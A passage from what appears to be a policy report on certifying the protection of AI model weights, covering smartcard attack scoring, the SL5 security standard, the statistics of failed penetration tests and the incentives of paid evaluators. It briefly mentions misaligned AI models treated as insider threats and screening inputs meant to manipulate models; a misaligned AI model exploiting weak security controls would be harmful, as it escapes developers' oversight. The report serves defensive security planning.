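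| Samples of the product | 0 (under 10) to 3 (over 100) | 0 to 6 | Under 10 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | 0 (none) to 7 (several custom-made types) | 0 to 8 | Specialised | 3 + 4 |
| Special test samples | 0 to 9 | Not allowed | None needed | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **8 + 10 = 18** |

A score of 16 to 20 counts as basic, 21 to 24 as enhanced-basic, 25 to 30 as moderate and 31 or more as high. A score below 16 gets no rating. At 18, a chip with this flaw resists only attackers of basic potential. ENISA then puts the same chip, with the flaw unchanged, in packaging that is harder to remove, so reaching the flaw takes more effort. Boards and resin around the chip raise the score to 21, and gluing it to a second chip that it needs in order to work raises the score to 24.

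The easiest attack the laboratory can find determines the rating, so blocking one route does not raise the rating if an easier one remains open. This method suits the threat of theft, because a thief can choose the route. Scoring attacks still involves judgement. The evaluator has to justify each score, the developer may challenge it, and the certification body decides if they cannot agree.

The method also compensates for the evaluator's limited time. Testing a new chip at the strictest grade takes about three person-months, far less than a determined attacker might spend. The developer can therefore speed up the work by lending the laboratory special samples, such as ones with some protections switched off or with a secret the evaluator already knows. The evaluator then calculates two scores. One estimates the effort an attacker would need without the sample. The other measures the evaluator's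 own effort, plus as many as nine points for the difficulty of obtaining such a sample. Normally the lower score stands. An evaluator of weight protection could similarly start with an employee's credentials and a map of the network, then add the estimated cost of bribing someone for them.

### From smartcards to a company

The smartcard scoring method is the closest precedent for RAND's security levels, which also define protection by the strength of the attacker. RAND's experts rated attacks from 1 to 5, assuming the target was an average technology company. With a scoring method, an evaluator could rate an attack on a particular developer and justify the score. But the smartcard numbers would need a lot of adjustment.

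The top band starts too low and has no upper limit. An attack scores exactly 31 if an expert needs more than a month to devise it and less than a month to repeat it, uses equipment that costs no more than €200,000, and has information that the maker restricts to particular teams. Ten criminals with several months and $1 million, RAND's example for SL3, could plausibly afford that attack, so a card rated high might still fall to an attacker of SL3 strength. An attack that needed a thousand people would be in the same band.

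The score would also have to leave out the points for exploitation. ENISA allows none when an attacker who opens one card finds a master key common to all the cards, because nobody then has to repeat the attack. Weights are like that master key. Counted this way, the laser attack would score 8 instead of 18.

On the other hand, a thief can buy ten smartcards and ruin nine of them in private, but cannot buy copies of a data centre to practise on, and the company may notice an intruder. For payment terminals and similar equipment, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) accounts for this with a factor called the window of opportunity. An attack that carries no risk of detection gets no points for it. One that requires access for under an hour gets one point for identification and one for exploitation, and one that requires a week or more gets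 four and five. A method for AI developers would need to give this factor much more weight, because companies rely heavily on detection to protect themselves.

Most thefts of weights would combine several steps, such as a stolen password followed by a software flaw and then a slow transfer of data. Evaluators using the smartcard method score a sequence of steps as one attack, but only within a single device. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that writes specifications for secure chips, said in slides comparing scoring methods that multi-part attacks were "not really considered". It also said that remote attacks matter far more than physical ones for connected devices.

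No scoring method can rate an attack that the evaluator fails to find. The British PIN pads that researchers found easy to tamper with had been evaluated against a profile that, according to Anderson and Fuloria, put the cost of tampering with one device at $25,000 or more.

### The SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues started from the strongest attacker RAND describes and worked towards a list of measures. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose technical group of about 100 people includes engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The project aims for AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

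The first revision, version 0.1 of March 2026, is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. An overlay keeps the catalogue's wording and adds guidance or fills in values. This one covers 43 controls in 10 families, and nearly half of the controls concern communications or the supply chain. Thiergart and colleagues chose measures such as buildings and chips because a developer needs years to prepare them.

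The central design is a network, with no connection to the outside, for developing and running models. Inside it, "Weight Enclaves" hold every system that reads the weights directly. Only tested and cryptographically signed code runs there, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. Two authorised people must be present in the protected areas at all times. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, each validated to at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic.

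Thiergart and colleagues leave much to later revisions. They have not yet mapped their requirements onto Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's baseline for secret data in the cloud, which will supply most of the ordinary controls. They treat misaligned AI models as a kind of insider threat but include no measures specific to them. They have not yet set a number for the cap on outgoing data, which works only if the weights are much larger than everything the enclave legitimately has to send out.

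The standard contains very little about how to verify compliance. Its physical requirements come from the US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The government accredits those rooms, but under the SL5 version the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager does the accrediting. An appendix lists as an open question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. The overlay includes nothing from the NIST family of controls on assessment and authorisation. It does require developers to test whether data can get out, which is a true attack test, but each developer decides how often to run it.

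An outside evaluator could still check much of it. The evaluator could measure the cap on outgoing data, and the standard already directs developers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, for example by confirming that the chips reject unsigned code. Tests of other requirements would be much less informative. Developers must screen all incoming data for content designed to manipulate their models, yet Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. An auditor could confirm that the screening runs but learn almost nothing about whether it would stop a state attacker.

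As with the lock standards, companies that would have to comply helped to shape the criteria. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, along with a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, and state that being listed does not imply endorsement. Even so, the criteria do not seem easy to meet. The AI chips now on sale cannot meet some of the requirements, and their makers exclude physical attack from the threats they design against.

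### How much a failed attack proves

Suppose a developer does invite attackers in for *n* exercises, and they fail every time. If the exercises are independent and each has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which *n* failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

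| Exercises, all failed | Success rate the results cannot rule out | Time needed at four a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3 months |
| 4 | 53% | 1 year |
| 10 | 26% | 2½ years |
| 20 | 14% | 5 years |
| 59 | 5% | 15 years |
| 299 | 1% | 75 years |

Ten failed attacks in a row are compatible with an attacker who gets in one time in four. Even that estimate assumes the exercises are independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If the same team tries the same techniques ten times, the results are closer to one exercise than ten. The developer also keeps changing its systems, so the early exercises tested a network that no longer exists.

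The number of exercises needed depends on how reliably a system at each level must stop its attacker, which RAND defines loosely. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attacker, while an SL5 system "could plausibly thwart" one. If "likely" means four times out of five, an evaluator would need to see 14 failed attacks in a row. At RAND's maximum budgets, 14 full-scale exercises would cost $14 million for SL3, $140 million for SL4 and $14 billion for SL5, and each SL5 exercise would last several years. A leading AI company could pay for the SL3 programme, but nobody is going to run the SL5 one.

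In practice the evaluator would use a smaller team and have to guess how it compares with the real attacker. Ten people working for three months put in 2.5 person-years, while RAND's SL4 attacker has 100 and its SL5 attacker has thousands. A leading state service also has software flaws unknown to others, and it can recruit or threaten employees in ways that a hired firm legally cannot. If such a service were three times as likely to succeed as the testers, 20 exercises in which the testers failed would still be consistent with a 42% chance of theft. The factor of three is invented, and the evaluator cannot measure the true one by testing the hired team.

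Evaluators can also estimate how many weaknesses a test missed. *System Evaluation and Assurance* describes planting errors deliberately and counting how many the testers find. If a developer plants 20 weaknesses and the testers find 14, they have caught 70%. If they also find seven real weaknesses, there were probably about ten, so about three remain. According to the chapter, the true number remaining is almost always higher, because undiscovered flaws tend to be unlike the ones people think to plant.

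Testers can also attack each layer of defence separately, starting from inside the previous one. Suppose ten attempts fail against each of four layers. Each result is consistent with a success rate as high as 26%, but at those rates an attacker who has to get through all four layers has less than a 0.5% chance. If the same 40 attempts were all made from the outside and failed, the bound would be 7%. The lower figure holds only if the layers fail independently. An administrator with access to several layers, or a flawed chip used in all of them, would invalidate it, so someone has to examine the design for such shared weaknesses.

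### Can anyone certify protection against a state?

Some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The argument for that view is that weights are only valuable in use, so they have to sit in the memory of thousands of chips that other companies made, in buildings that employees enter every day. The attacker has years to find one weak supplier or one person in debt. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, is more hopeful about the future but agrees that no existing facility can both make full use of leading AI systems and defend them against such an operation. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's description of its own project, predicts that on the default path SL5 will probably arrive only after AI systems have automated AI research.

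Companies may also adopt weaker substitutes for the measures and treat them as equivalent. The SL5 standard already replaces government security clearances with private vetting, which Thiergart and colleagues describe as inherently limited. They are open about the substitution and suggest that developers may need government help, but a certificate would probably name the level without including the caveat.

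People disagree about whether SL5 is achievable, and there is no working example or failed attempt to settle the question. Nevo proposes a government feasibility study, followed by small pilot sites that run models without training them, and then full-scale facilities costing tens of billions of dollars. That seems a reasonable way to find out whether an SL5 facility can be built. People also disagree about whether anyone could show that it works, and there are three main replies to the statistical problem.

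One reply is to rely on the design, above all on a hardware limit on outgoing data. This is the most persuasive reply, because such a limit holds however clever the attacker is, provided that there is no second copy of the weights and nobody tampered with the device before delivery. But *System Evaluation and Assurance* notes that even mathematical proofs of security contain errors, and that people often prove the wrong thing. The IBM 4758 had a carefully verified core, yet attackers could still extract its keys through the software running above it.

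Another option is to use attackers as capable as the likely thieves. Nevo wants the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA to attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, physical intrusion and deception, and sometimes starting with an insider's credentials. Developers would have to fix critical findings quickly. Commercial testers cannot reproduce some of these techniques, so using the agencies would narrow the gap in capability between testers and thieves. There would still be few exercises. The agencies might also hold back their best methods, because they can no longer use a flaw elsewhere once they reveal it to a developer who fixes it.

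The remaining reply is to use classified intelligence. An agency that watches foreign services may know which techniques they have, which developers they are targeting and whether they already hold a stolen model. Nevo proposes dedicated collection on threats to AI systems and faster security clearances, so that key industry staff can see the results. Such intelligence could reveal that a certified developer had already lost its weights, even if inspections had found no sign of the theft. The absence of such a report is harder to interpret, because the agency may have missed the theft.

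Government testing and intelligence would probably give the strongest evidence of whether protection meets SL4 or SL5, but most of those relying on the certification could not see that evidence. A customer would learn that an agency was satisfied, but not what its team had tried or how close it came to succeeding. Foreign governments would have to rely on the judgment of an intelligence service that may also be spying on them.

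## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

In most certification schemes, the organisation that wants the certificate hires the evaluator. A software maker picks one of the licensed laboratories, an online shop picks a scanning company, and an AI developer picks the accounting firm that writes its SOC 2 report. Even a good test method needs an evaluator who wants to find weaknesses, but the client paying for the test would usually prefer that the evaluator find few.

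### Anderson's argument

Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, traced the trouble in 2001 to the switch from the Orange Book's government evaluators, who worked for the party relying on the result, to laboratories paid by the vendor, which he called "a pernicious innovation". He and his colleagues added to the argument in later papers, and it comes down to four premises:

1. The vendor chooses the laboratory and pays it.
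2. The vendor wants the certificate and gains little from a hard examination, so it looks for the laboratory that asks the fewest questions, charges the least or finishes soonest.
3. Buyers treat certificates from all licensed laboratories as equal, so a strict laboratory cannot charge extra for being strict and loses clients.
4. The regulator could stop this by withdrawing the licences of careless laboratories, but it hesitates to do so.

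If all four hold, standards sink towards the laxest work that the regulator will accept.

In atsec's *Vendor Viewpoints (from a Lab)*, the manager of a US evaluation laboratory collected comments from Common Criteria vendors, several of whom wanted quicker and cheaper evaluations. He wanted faster evaluations too, but pointed out that lowering the cost means doing less work, and so less scrutiny. One of his vendors had taken a more difficult route because its customers were asking for a particular assurance level. So a vendor will accept a harder evaluation if buyers can see the difference and insist on it.

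Anderson and Fuloria compare security laboratories to the companies that sell A-levels, the British school-leaving exams. Schools choose the company whose exam they think is easiest, and universities don't like to favour one company's exam over another's because the government regulates all the companies. By 2007 the head of one exam company admitted that declining standards were a problem. Murdoch and colleagues report that security laboratories with high standards complain of losing business as a result. This is the laboratories' own account, and a laboratory that lost clients for another reason might well give the same explanation.

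A regulator that has licensed a laboratory has a reason to hesitate before challenging it. In the late 1990s Britain and Germany objected to French proposals for digital tachographs, which record how long a lorry driver has been at the wheel, because they thought the proposals were insecure and favoured French suppliers. The French wrote a protection profile to suit their industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the British government accepted the French design, even though this made the roads somewhat less safe, rather than challenge a laboratory it had licensed itself and undermine confidence in the whole system.

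Anderson and Fuloria knew of no Common Criteria laboratory that had ever lost its licence, however many flaws later turned up in products it had evaluated. Murdoch and colleagues repeated the statement in 2012. No revocation for poor work seems to have attracted attention since then, but public registers would not reliably show one. The German register, BSI's *List of CC (Common Criteria)/ITSEC (Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria) testing laboratories*, gives the date of each laboratory's first accreditation (1992 for two of them) and the date its current one expires. Because it lists only current licence holders, it doesn't show who has left or why, and an authority could let a licence expire instead of revoking it. The Dutch accreditation body, RvA, does publish the names of those it suspends or removes, but its *Suspensions and withdrawals* explains that these can be voluntary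 as well as imposed. The statement may therefore be out of date, but a revocation that attracted no attention would not have deterred other laboratories.

### Three laboratories

The choice of laboratory can matter even if every laboratory is honest. Suppose 100 companies with strong security and 100 with weak security apply for a certificate. Each strong applicant has a 95% chance of passing at any laboratory. Each weak applicant has a 10% chance at the strictest laboratory, 30% at the middle one and 60% at the most lenient.

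If applicants choose their laboratory, every weak applicant goes to the lenient one, and 60 weak applicants pass along with 95 strong ones. A certificate holder then has a 95 / (95 + 60), or 61%, chance of being strong. If an authority instead assigns laboratories at random, weak applicants pass at the average rate of 33%.

| How applicants reach a laboratory | Strong applicants certified | Weak applicants certified | Chance that a certificate holder is strong |
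|---|---|---|---|
| They choose | 95 | 60 | 61% |
| Random assignment | 95 | 33 | 74% |
| All use the strictest | 95 | 10 | 90% |

A relying party who knew nothing about an applicant would have put the chance that it was strong at 50%, so a certificate from the free market adds very little information. It adds even less if companies that fail can try another laboratory. A weak applicant willing to try all three laboratories passes at one of them with probability 1 − (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9), or 75%. Nearly every strong applicant passes too, so the chance that a certificate holder is strong drops to 57%.

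The strictest laboratory may also close, because weak applicants avoid it and strong ones have no reason to prefer it if buyers don't care who issued the certificate. If it closes and the authority then assigns applicants at random to the other two, the figure is 68% instead of 74%. Changing who chooses the evaluator therefore works better before the strict ones have closed.

### Do evaluators compete by being lenient?

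The best evidence on this comes from car emissions testing. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests carried out by more than 11,000 licensed garages and other facilities in New York State between 2007 and 2010. Garages cannot compete on the price of a test because the state fixes it, but they can attract customers by letting cars pass. An owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the following year. A garage that loses an owner also loses the repair work, worth more than $2,200 a year for one popular model.

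Bennett and colleagues counted how many rivals each facility had within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Each extra rival raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after they allowed for the car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so by their estimate, one more rival nearby meant that one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The effect kept growing up to about the sixth rival, though each one added less than the one before.

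To check whether garages close together were just learning tricks from each other, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 facilities, such as those of police departments and universities, that test only their own organisation's vehicles. These facilities have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when they had neighbours. Competition also had little effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages, and a larger effect on cars for which a mechanic could more easily cheat by erasing the stored fault codes before the test. It increased leniency more at recently opened garages than at established ones. Garages weren't randomly assigned to neighbourhoods, so this isn't an experiment, but it is hard to think of an explanation other than competition for customers that fits all of these patterns.

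CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* describes research that found firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. Whether competition improves or worsens a business's behavior probably depends on what its customers want. A buyer who learns that a manufacturer has cut corners can switch to a rival to avoid harm, but the owner of a polluting car switches to a rival tester to get a pass, and other people breathe the exhaust. Someone buying a certificate of weight protection could be in the car owner's position, since most of the harm from stolen weights would fall on others.

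### What the certificates were worth

If weak applicants can easily get certified, they may want certificates more than strong ones do. TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal for up to $7,999 a year and relied largely on their self-assessments. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked about half a million popular sites, with and without the seal, using data from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed each site's programs on a virtual computer and looked for spyware.

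By this measure, 94.6% of sites with a TRUSTe seal were trustworthy, compared with 97.5% of sites without one. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites held the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. The difference persisted when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which can fail the test in more ways.

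Edelman also found evidence that certified sites had become less trustworthy over time. None of the sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by his later data, but 3.4% of those certified in January 2006 were. TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had concluded that none required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn the seal and that every site had to make changes before it was certified. Even if both statements are true, they do not affect Edelman's comparison, which concerned the sites that ended up with the seal. A better objection is that he measured something TRUSTe had never promised, because its rules did not restrict how much email a site sent or what its software did, though people who saw the seal probably did not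 know that.

TRUSTe's competitor BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail. Of the 287 sites with its privacy seal in Edelman's data, 284 (99%) were trustworthy, though with so few sites the advantage over uncertified ones could be chance. Although its seal was better than TRUSTe's, BBBOnLine built up a backlog of applications, reported only 631 certificates and then closed the programme to newcomers, while TRUSTe had about 1,550 members in early 2006.

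The payment card industry allows a more direct test, because its rules specify what an evaluator must find. Every merchant needs a remote security scan each quarter, and for most online shops the only other check is a questionnaire they fill in themselves. The merchant picks the scanning company, and the merchant's bank relies on the result. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a remote scan could in principle detect. They posed as an ordinary merchant and hired six scanning services. After each scan they repaired only what the company required, and had the shop scanned again until the company certified it.

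| Scanning service | Listed price | On the industry's approved list | Flaws found, out of 29 | Failed the shop for exposing its database to the internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | No |
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | Yes |
| Scanner 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | No |
| Scanner 4 (uses Scanner 1's system) | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | No |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | Yes |
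| Scanner 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | No |

All six evaluators certified an online shop that still had serious flaws. The strictest certified it with seven of its 29 flaws unfixed, and the most lenient with at least 25. None noticed that the shop accepted customers' login details over an unencrypted connection.

Some of these failures were technical. The scanners sent tens of thousands of requests, evidently looking for a way to slip database commands into the login page, and missed the two openings that Rahaman and colleagues had planted. But every scanner detected the exposed database. The industry's guideline calls for an automatic failure, yet four of the six services listed it as a minor matter and issued the certificate. The scans ran automatically, so the leniency was built into the product rather than granted as a favour to a particular client. Paying more didn't guarantee strictness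 either, since the $250 service failed the shop for a flaw that the $2,995 service let through.

Rahaman and colleagues then ran a gentler scan on 1,203 real shopping and other websites that took card payments, and found at least one flaw that should have prevented certification on 86% of them. They assumed that the sites had passed the scans banks require, but could not confirm it. Much of the 86% comes from one fault, a missing check on scripts loaded from elsewhere, which affected 63% of sites. More serious flaws were rarer, with 14% of sites handling sensitive information without encryption and 5% exposing a database. The study shows that several levels of strictness were on sale under the same name. It doesn't show the effect Anderson's argument would predict, that lenient scanners gained customers at the expense of strict ones.

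### When nobody can discipline the evaluator

The British PIN pads sold as "Common Criteria Evaluated" illustrate Anderson's argument in a case with no regulator at all. One model, the Ingenico i3300, had a compartment at the back with room for a bugging device. Murdoch and colleagues report that a criminal only had to cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a line that carried customers' PINs unencrypted. Criminals were already making similar attacks before the researchers published theirs.

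The profile required a PIN pad to detect such devices or respond so that they did no harm. The banks' trade association kept the laboratory's name secret, so outsiders could not press the regulator to withdraw the laboratory's licence. The laboratory's only audience was the industry that had commissioned the work.

Bank customers bore some of the consequences. When customers disputed withdrawals or purchases they said they had not made, banks asked courts and adjudicators to treat certification as evidence that the system was sound, and often did not disclose the reports. Anderson had warned in 2001 that a certificate could leave a user worse off than no certificate, because a court might be less willing to order the release of a certified product's technical documents. AI developers could likewise use a certificate after a theft as evidence that they had taken reasonable care.

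In March 2026 a dispute broke out over a newer kind of intermediary, the start-up Delve, whose software collects the evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits and which also introduces customers to auditors. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) accused the company of producing fake evidence and of writing conclusions that audit firms then signed. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, DeepDelver is a group of anonymous former customers who relied on a leaked internal spreadsheet. Delve denies the accusations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company replied that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates.

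The allegations are unproven and are weak evidence of how often this happens. Even on Delve's own account, though, no party bears much responsibility. One company prepares the evidence, another gives the opinion, and the customer wants the report mainly to close a sale. The reader of the report has no contract with either company and cannot easily tell how much the auditor checked for itself.

### The Gujarat experiment

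Most of this evidence shows that something goes wrong when applicants choose the evaluator. The strongest evidence on whether a different arrangement would do better comes from audits of factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment on this system.

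Plants in the control group carried on choosing and paying their own auditors. For plants in the treatment group, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could not reward or punish its auditor.
- Independent agencies repeated a random selection of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
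- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reporting.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figure was typically higher. Auditors in the treatment group reported more truthfully and falsely reported far fewer plants as meeting the standard. Duflo and colleagues also found that the plants in this group cut their pollution. This matters most to anyone designing a certificate, because more honest reports would be of limited use if the plants had kept polluting as before.

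The experiment is stronger evidence for Anderson's diagnosis than any of the security cases, because the researchers changed the incentives themselves and had a control group. However, the experiment cannot show which of the changes caused the effect. A scheme that copied only the random assignment might have a much smaller effect, or none.

Back-checks are also harder to do for security than for smoke. Measurements of the same chimney by two competent people should roughly agree, so a large difference suggests that one of them cheated. But competent teams attacking the same network may find quite different weaknesses, so a laboratory that finds a flaw another one missed has not shown that the other was lax. Anderson gave the example of a program with a million bugs, in which even a huge testing effort would probably miss the particular bug that an attacker came across. A back-check works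 better if the checker already knows what flaws are there, which is why the shop with 35 planted flaws was such a good test of scanning companies.

### Licences, published reports and inspectors

If the applicant continues to pay the evaluator, something else has to deter leniency. A simple model shows how strong the threat of losing a licence would have to be. An evaluator has *n* clients who each pay the same fee, and it finds that one of them should fail. If it fails that client, it loses one fee. If it passes the client, the regulator rechecks the report with probability *q*, finds it wrong, and then withdraws the licence with probability *r*, which costs the evaluator all *n* fees. The expected loss from passing the client is greater than the loss from failing it only if *q* × *r* × *n* is greater than 1.

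| Clients | Share of reports to recheck if the regulator always withdraws the licence | Share to recheck if it does so one time in four |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 4% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 4 | 25% | 100% |

These are break-even points, so the regulator would have to do slightly better in each case. If it never withdraws a licence, *r* is zero and no amount of rechecking will help, which is Anderson and Fuloria's complaint about Common Criteria. Their suggestion was to "shoot a CLEF from time to time" to encourage the other licensed laboratories. Central payment changes the calculation more, because a strict evaluator no longer loses a fee, so even a small risk of punishment makes honesty the better choice.

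Regulators elsewhere do withdraw licences. According to Bennett and colleagues, New York's motor vehicle department carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of emissions testers in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended another 109. Together these amount to around 1.5% of the facilities in their data. They still found that competition made garages more lenient in those years, so the penalties did not remove the problem, though it might have been worse without them. New York can also close 66 garages and still leave drivers with others to use.

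The three-laboratory example assumes that buyers treat all certificates alike, and publishing evaluators' reports could change that. If each certificate names the laboratory and buyers know the laboratories' records, strong applicants have a reason to choose the strictest one, because its certificates are worth more. A weak applicant can apply there too, with a one-in-ten chance of passing, or stay with the lenient laboratory and reveal its weakness. Common Criteria and FIPS 140 already publish certification reports. SOC 2 reports normally go only to customers who agree to keep them confidential, so it is hard to compile a record of which auditors miss problems. A full report on weight protection would also help thieves, but a certifier could still publish who did the evaluation, how long it took, what they had access to and how often that evaluator had failed applicants.

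American accounting offers a model in which the client still pays the auditor but the law regulates their relationship. After the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register the firms that audit listed companies, inspect samples of their work and punish bad audits. The act also moved the hiring of auditors from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors, and barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The Board does not oversee SOC 2 reports, even though accounting firms write them. A similar board for security evaluators would need inspectors who can judge the quality of a penetration test, and such people are scarcer than accountants.

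A government could also make evaluators liable. Edelman proposes that certifiers who fall short of a reasonable standard of care should be liable for their worst mistakes, though he notes that similar claims against auditors and credit rating agencies have had mixed results. TRUSTe's terms at the time barred users from relying on its certificates. The damage from stolen weights could exceed what an evaluator could pay, so liability would work mainly as a threat of bankruptcy, and competent firms might refuse the job.

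Anderson and Fuloria distrust most of these remedies. They argue that, for industrial control systems, regulating the certifiers is probably a bad idea and buyers should take charge instead. A refinery owner understands the equipment, can tell suppliers which certificate it will accept, and loses money if a saboteur gets in. Shell had made such an agreement with one certification company. This restores an advantage of the Orange Book, under which the party relying on the result ran the evaluation. Model weights have no equivalent of the refinery owner, and the closest thing to a relying party with both a stake and some expertise is a government.

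### Few developers and few evaluators

Car inspection in New York involves thousands of garages and millions of cars, whereas a scheme for certifying the protection of the most capable models' weights would have perhaps five or ten applicants. The outside assessors who already work inside some AI companies come from a handful of organisations.

With so few applicants, each evaluator depends heavily on each client. If five developers share three specialist evaluators, each evaluator has fewer than two clients on average. In the licence model, a regulator that rechecked every report would then have to be willing to withdraw the licence at least 60% of the time. A large accounting firm depends less on any one developer because it has thousands of other clients. But the people who can judge whether a state could gain access to a cluster of AI chips are more likely to work in small specialist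 firms or in government.

Scarcity also makes the threat of withdrawing a licence less believable. Britain would not challenge one laboratory over tachographs even though it had others to turn to. If a regulator has only three competent evaluators, withdrawing one licence removes a third of its capacity, and it may have to let certificates lapse while it finds a replacement. American regulators have faced a similar problem since 2002, when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed and left four firms to audit most large companies. For an AI evaluator, suspending a team or naming the person who signed a bad report would be a more credible penalty than closing the firm.

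One advantage of having few evaluators is that a developer has fewer places to shop. Bennett and colleagues cite a study in which bond ratings, which the bonds' issuers pay for, rose after a third rating agency entered the market. They also cite theoretical work in which a monopoly is less corrupt than two competing firms. A single evaluator for all developers would end the shopping, but it could become complacent, and there would be no other evaluator's work to compare with its own. The regulator would also find it almost impossible to dismiss the only evaluator.

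Licensing more firms quickly would not necessarily help. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the promoters of Iceland's medical database picked a licensed laboratory with little relevant expertise. A general security laboratory asked to examine a training cluster could also lack the relevant expertise. Among the garages, new entrants were the most inclined to be lenient when they had rivals nearby.

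Central payment seems the easiest of the Gujarat changes to carry over. Developers could pay a levy into a fund, and the fund could hire evaluators on multi-year contracts that developers could not end. Random assignment would achieve less. With three evaluators, a developer can guess which one it will get, and some pairings will be impossible because the evaluator has recently advised the developer or a close rival.

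Back-checks would need the most redesign. The scanning companies on the approved list had all passed a trial on a test system, supervised by the card industry's council, but they still did badly when Rahaman and colleagues hired them without identifying themselves. An evaluator that knows it is being tested will try harder than usual, and the fund couldn't copy this covert method because nobody can pose as a leading AI developer. The fund could instead ask a real developer to plant a few harmless faults before an evaluation without telling anyone at the evaluating firm. These might include a dummy weight file on a machine where the rules forbid one, or a logged copy with only one approval. If the evaluators miss most of these faults, the fund has evidence about their work that doesn't depend on a second team finding the same weaknesses as the first.

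## How long a certificate stays true

Even a careful evaluation describes one system on particular dates. Its result can stop being true when the system changes, and can lose its value when attackers learn something new, even if the system hasn't changed. The Ware Report recommended periodic recertification, but the right interval depends on how fast the system changes and how fast attackers improve.

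### Patched or certified

Suppose a laboratory evaluates version 1.0 of a product under Common Criteria or FIPS 140, a researcher later finds a flaw in it, and the maker fixes the flaw in version 1.1. The certificate covers only version 1.0, so a customer who installs the fix no longer runs the evaluated product. An office whose rules require certified products may have to use the version with the flaw. Both schemes have shorter procedures for small changes, but someone still has to show that a change is small.

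Anderson and Fuloria complain that Common Criteria works badly for products such as operating systems, which their makers patch every month. Windows Server 2003 with Service Pack 2 received an EAL4+ certificate in February 2008, and several vulnerabilities were discovered afterwards. With each patch, the software in use differed more from the version the laboratory had examined.

The Go programming language's cryptographic module is a recent example under FIPS 140. In February 2026 Geomys, which maintains the module, was still waiting for reviewers' first comments on version 1.0.0. Version 1.26.0 had already shipped, with faster encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Customers who required a finished validation could not use either version.

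### The FIPS 140 queue

For a FIPS 140 validation, a laboratory tests the module and sends a report to the US standards agency NIST, whose reviewers send back questions before issuing the certificate. NIST began accepting modules under the current version, FIPS 140-3, in 2022. By February 2024 it had certified only 19, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*.

NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) contained 181 modules on 30 November 2026. It had contained 236 in September 2025, according to conference slides by Lawlor (2025), and 244 in July 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026). These counts exclude modules that laboratories are still testing, and Lawlor counted another 243 of those.

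NIST gives the status of 172 of the 181 modules. Reviewers were working on 69, and 52 were waiting for a laboratory to answer comments. Only 13 were waiting for a review to start, and nine of those had joined the group since 28 October. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had been there since 2025, though a module also stays in this group until its laboratory pays NIST's fee.

The wait for a reviewer used to be much longer. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026) for an Amazon security component records 329 days before the review began and 48 more to the final stage. Another sec-certs entry, for an Intel component, records 250 days before the review and 91 more after it began.

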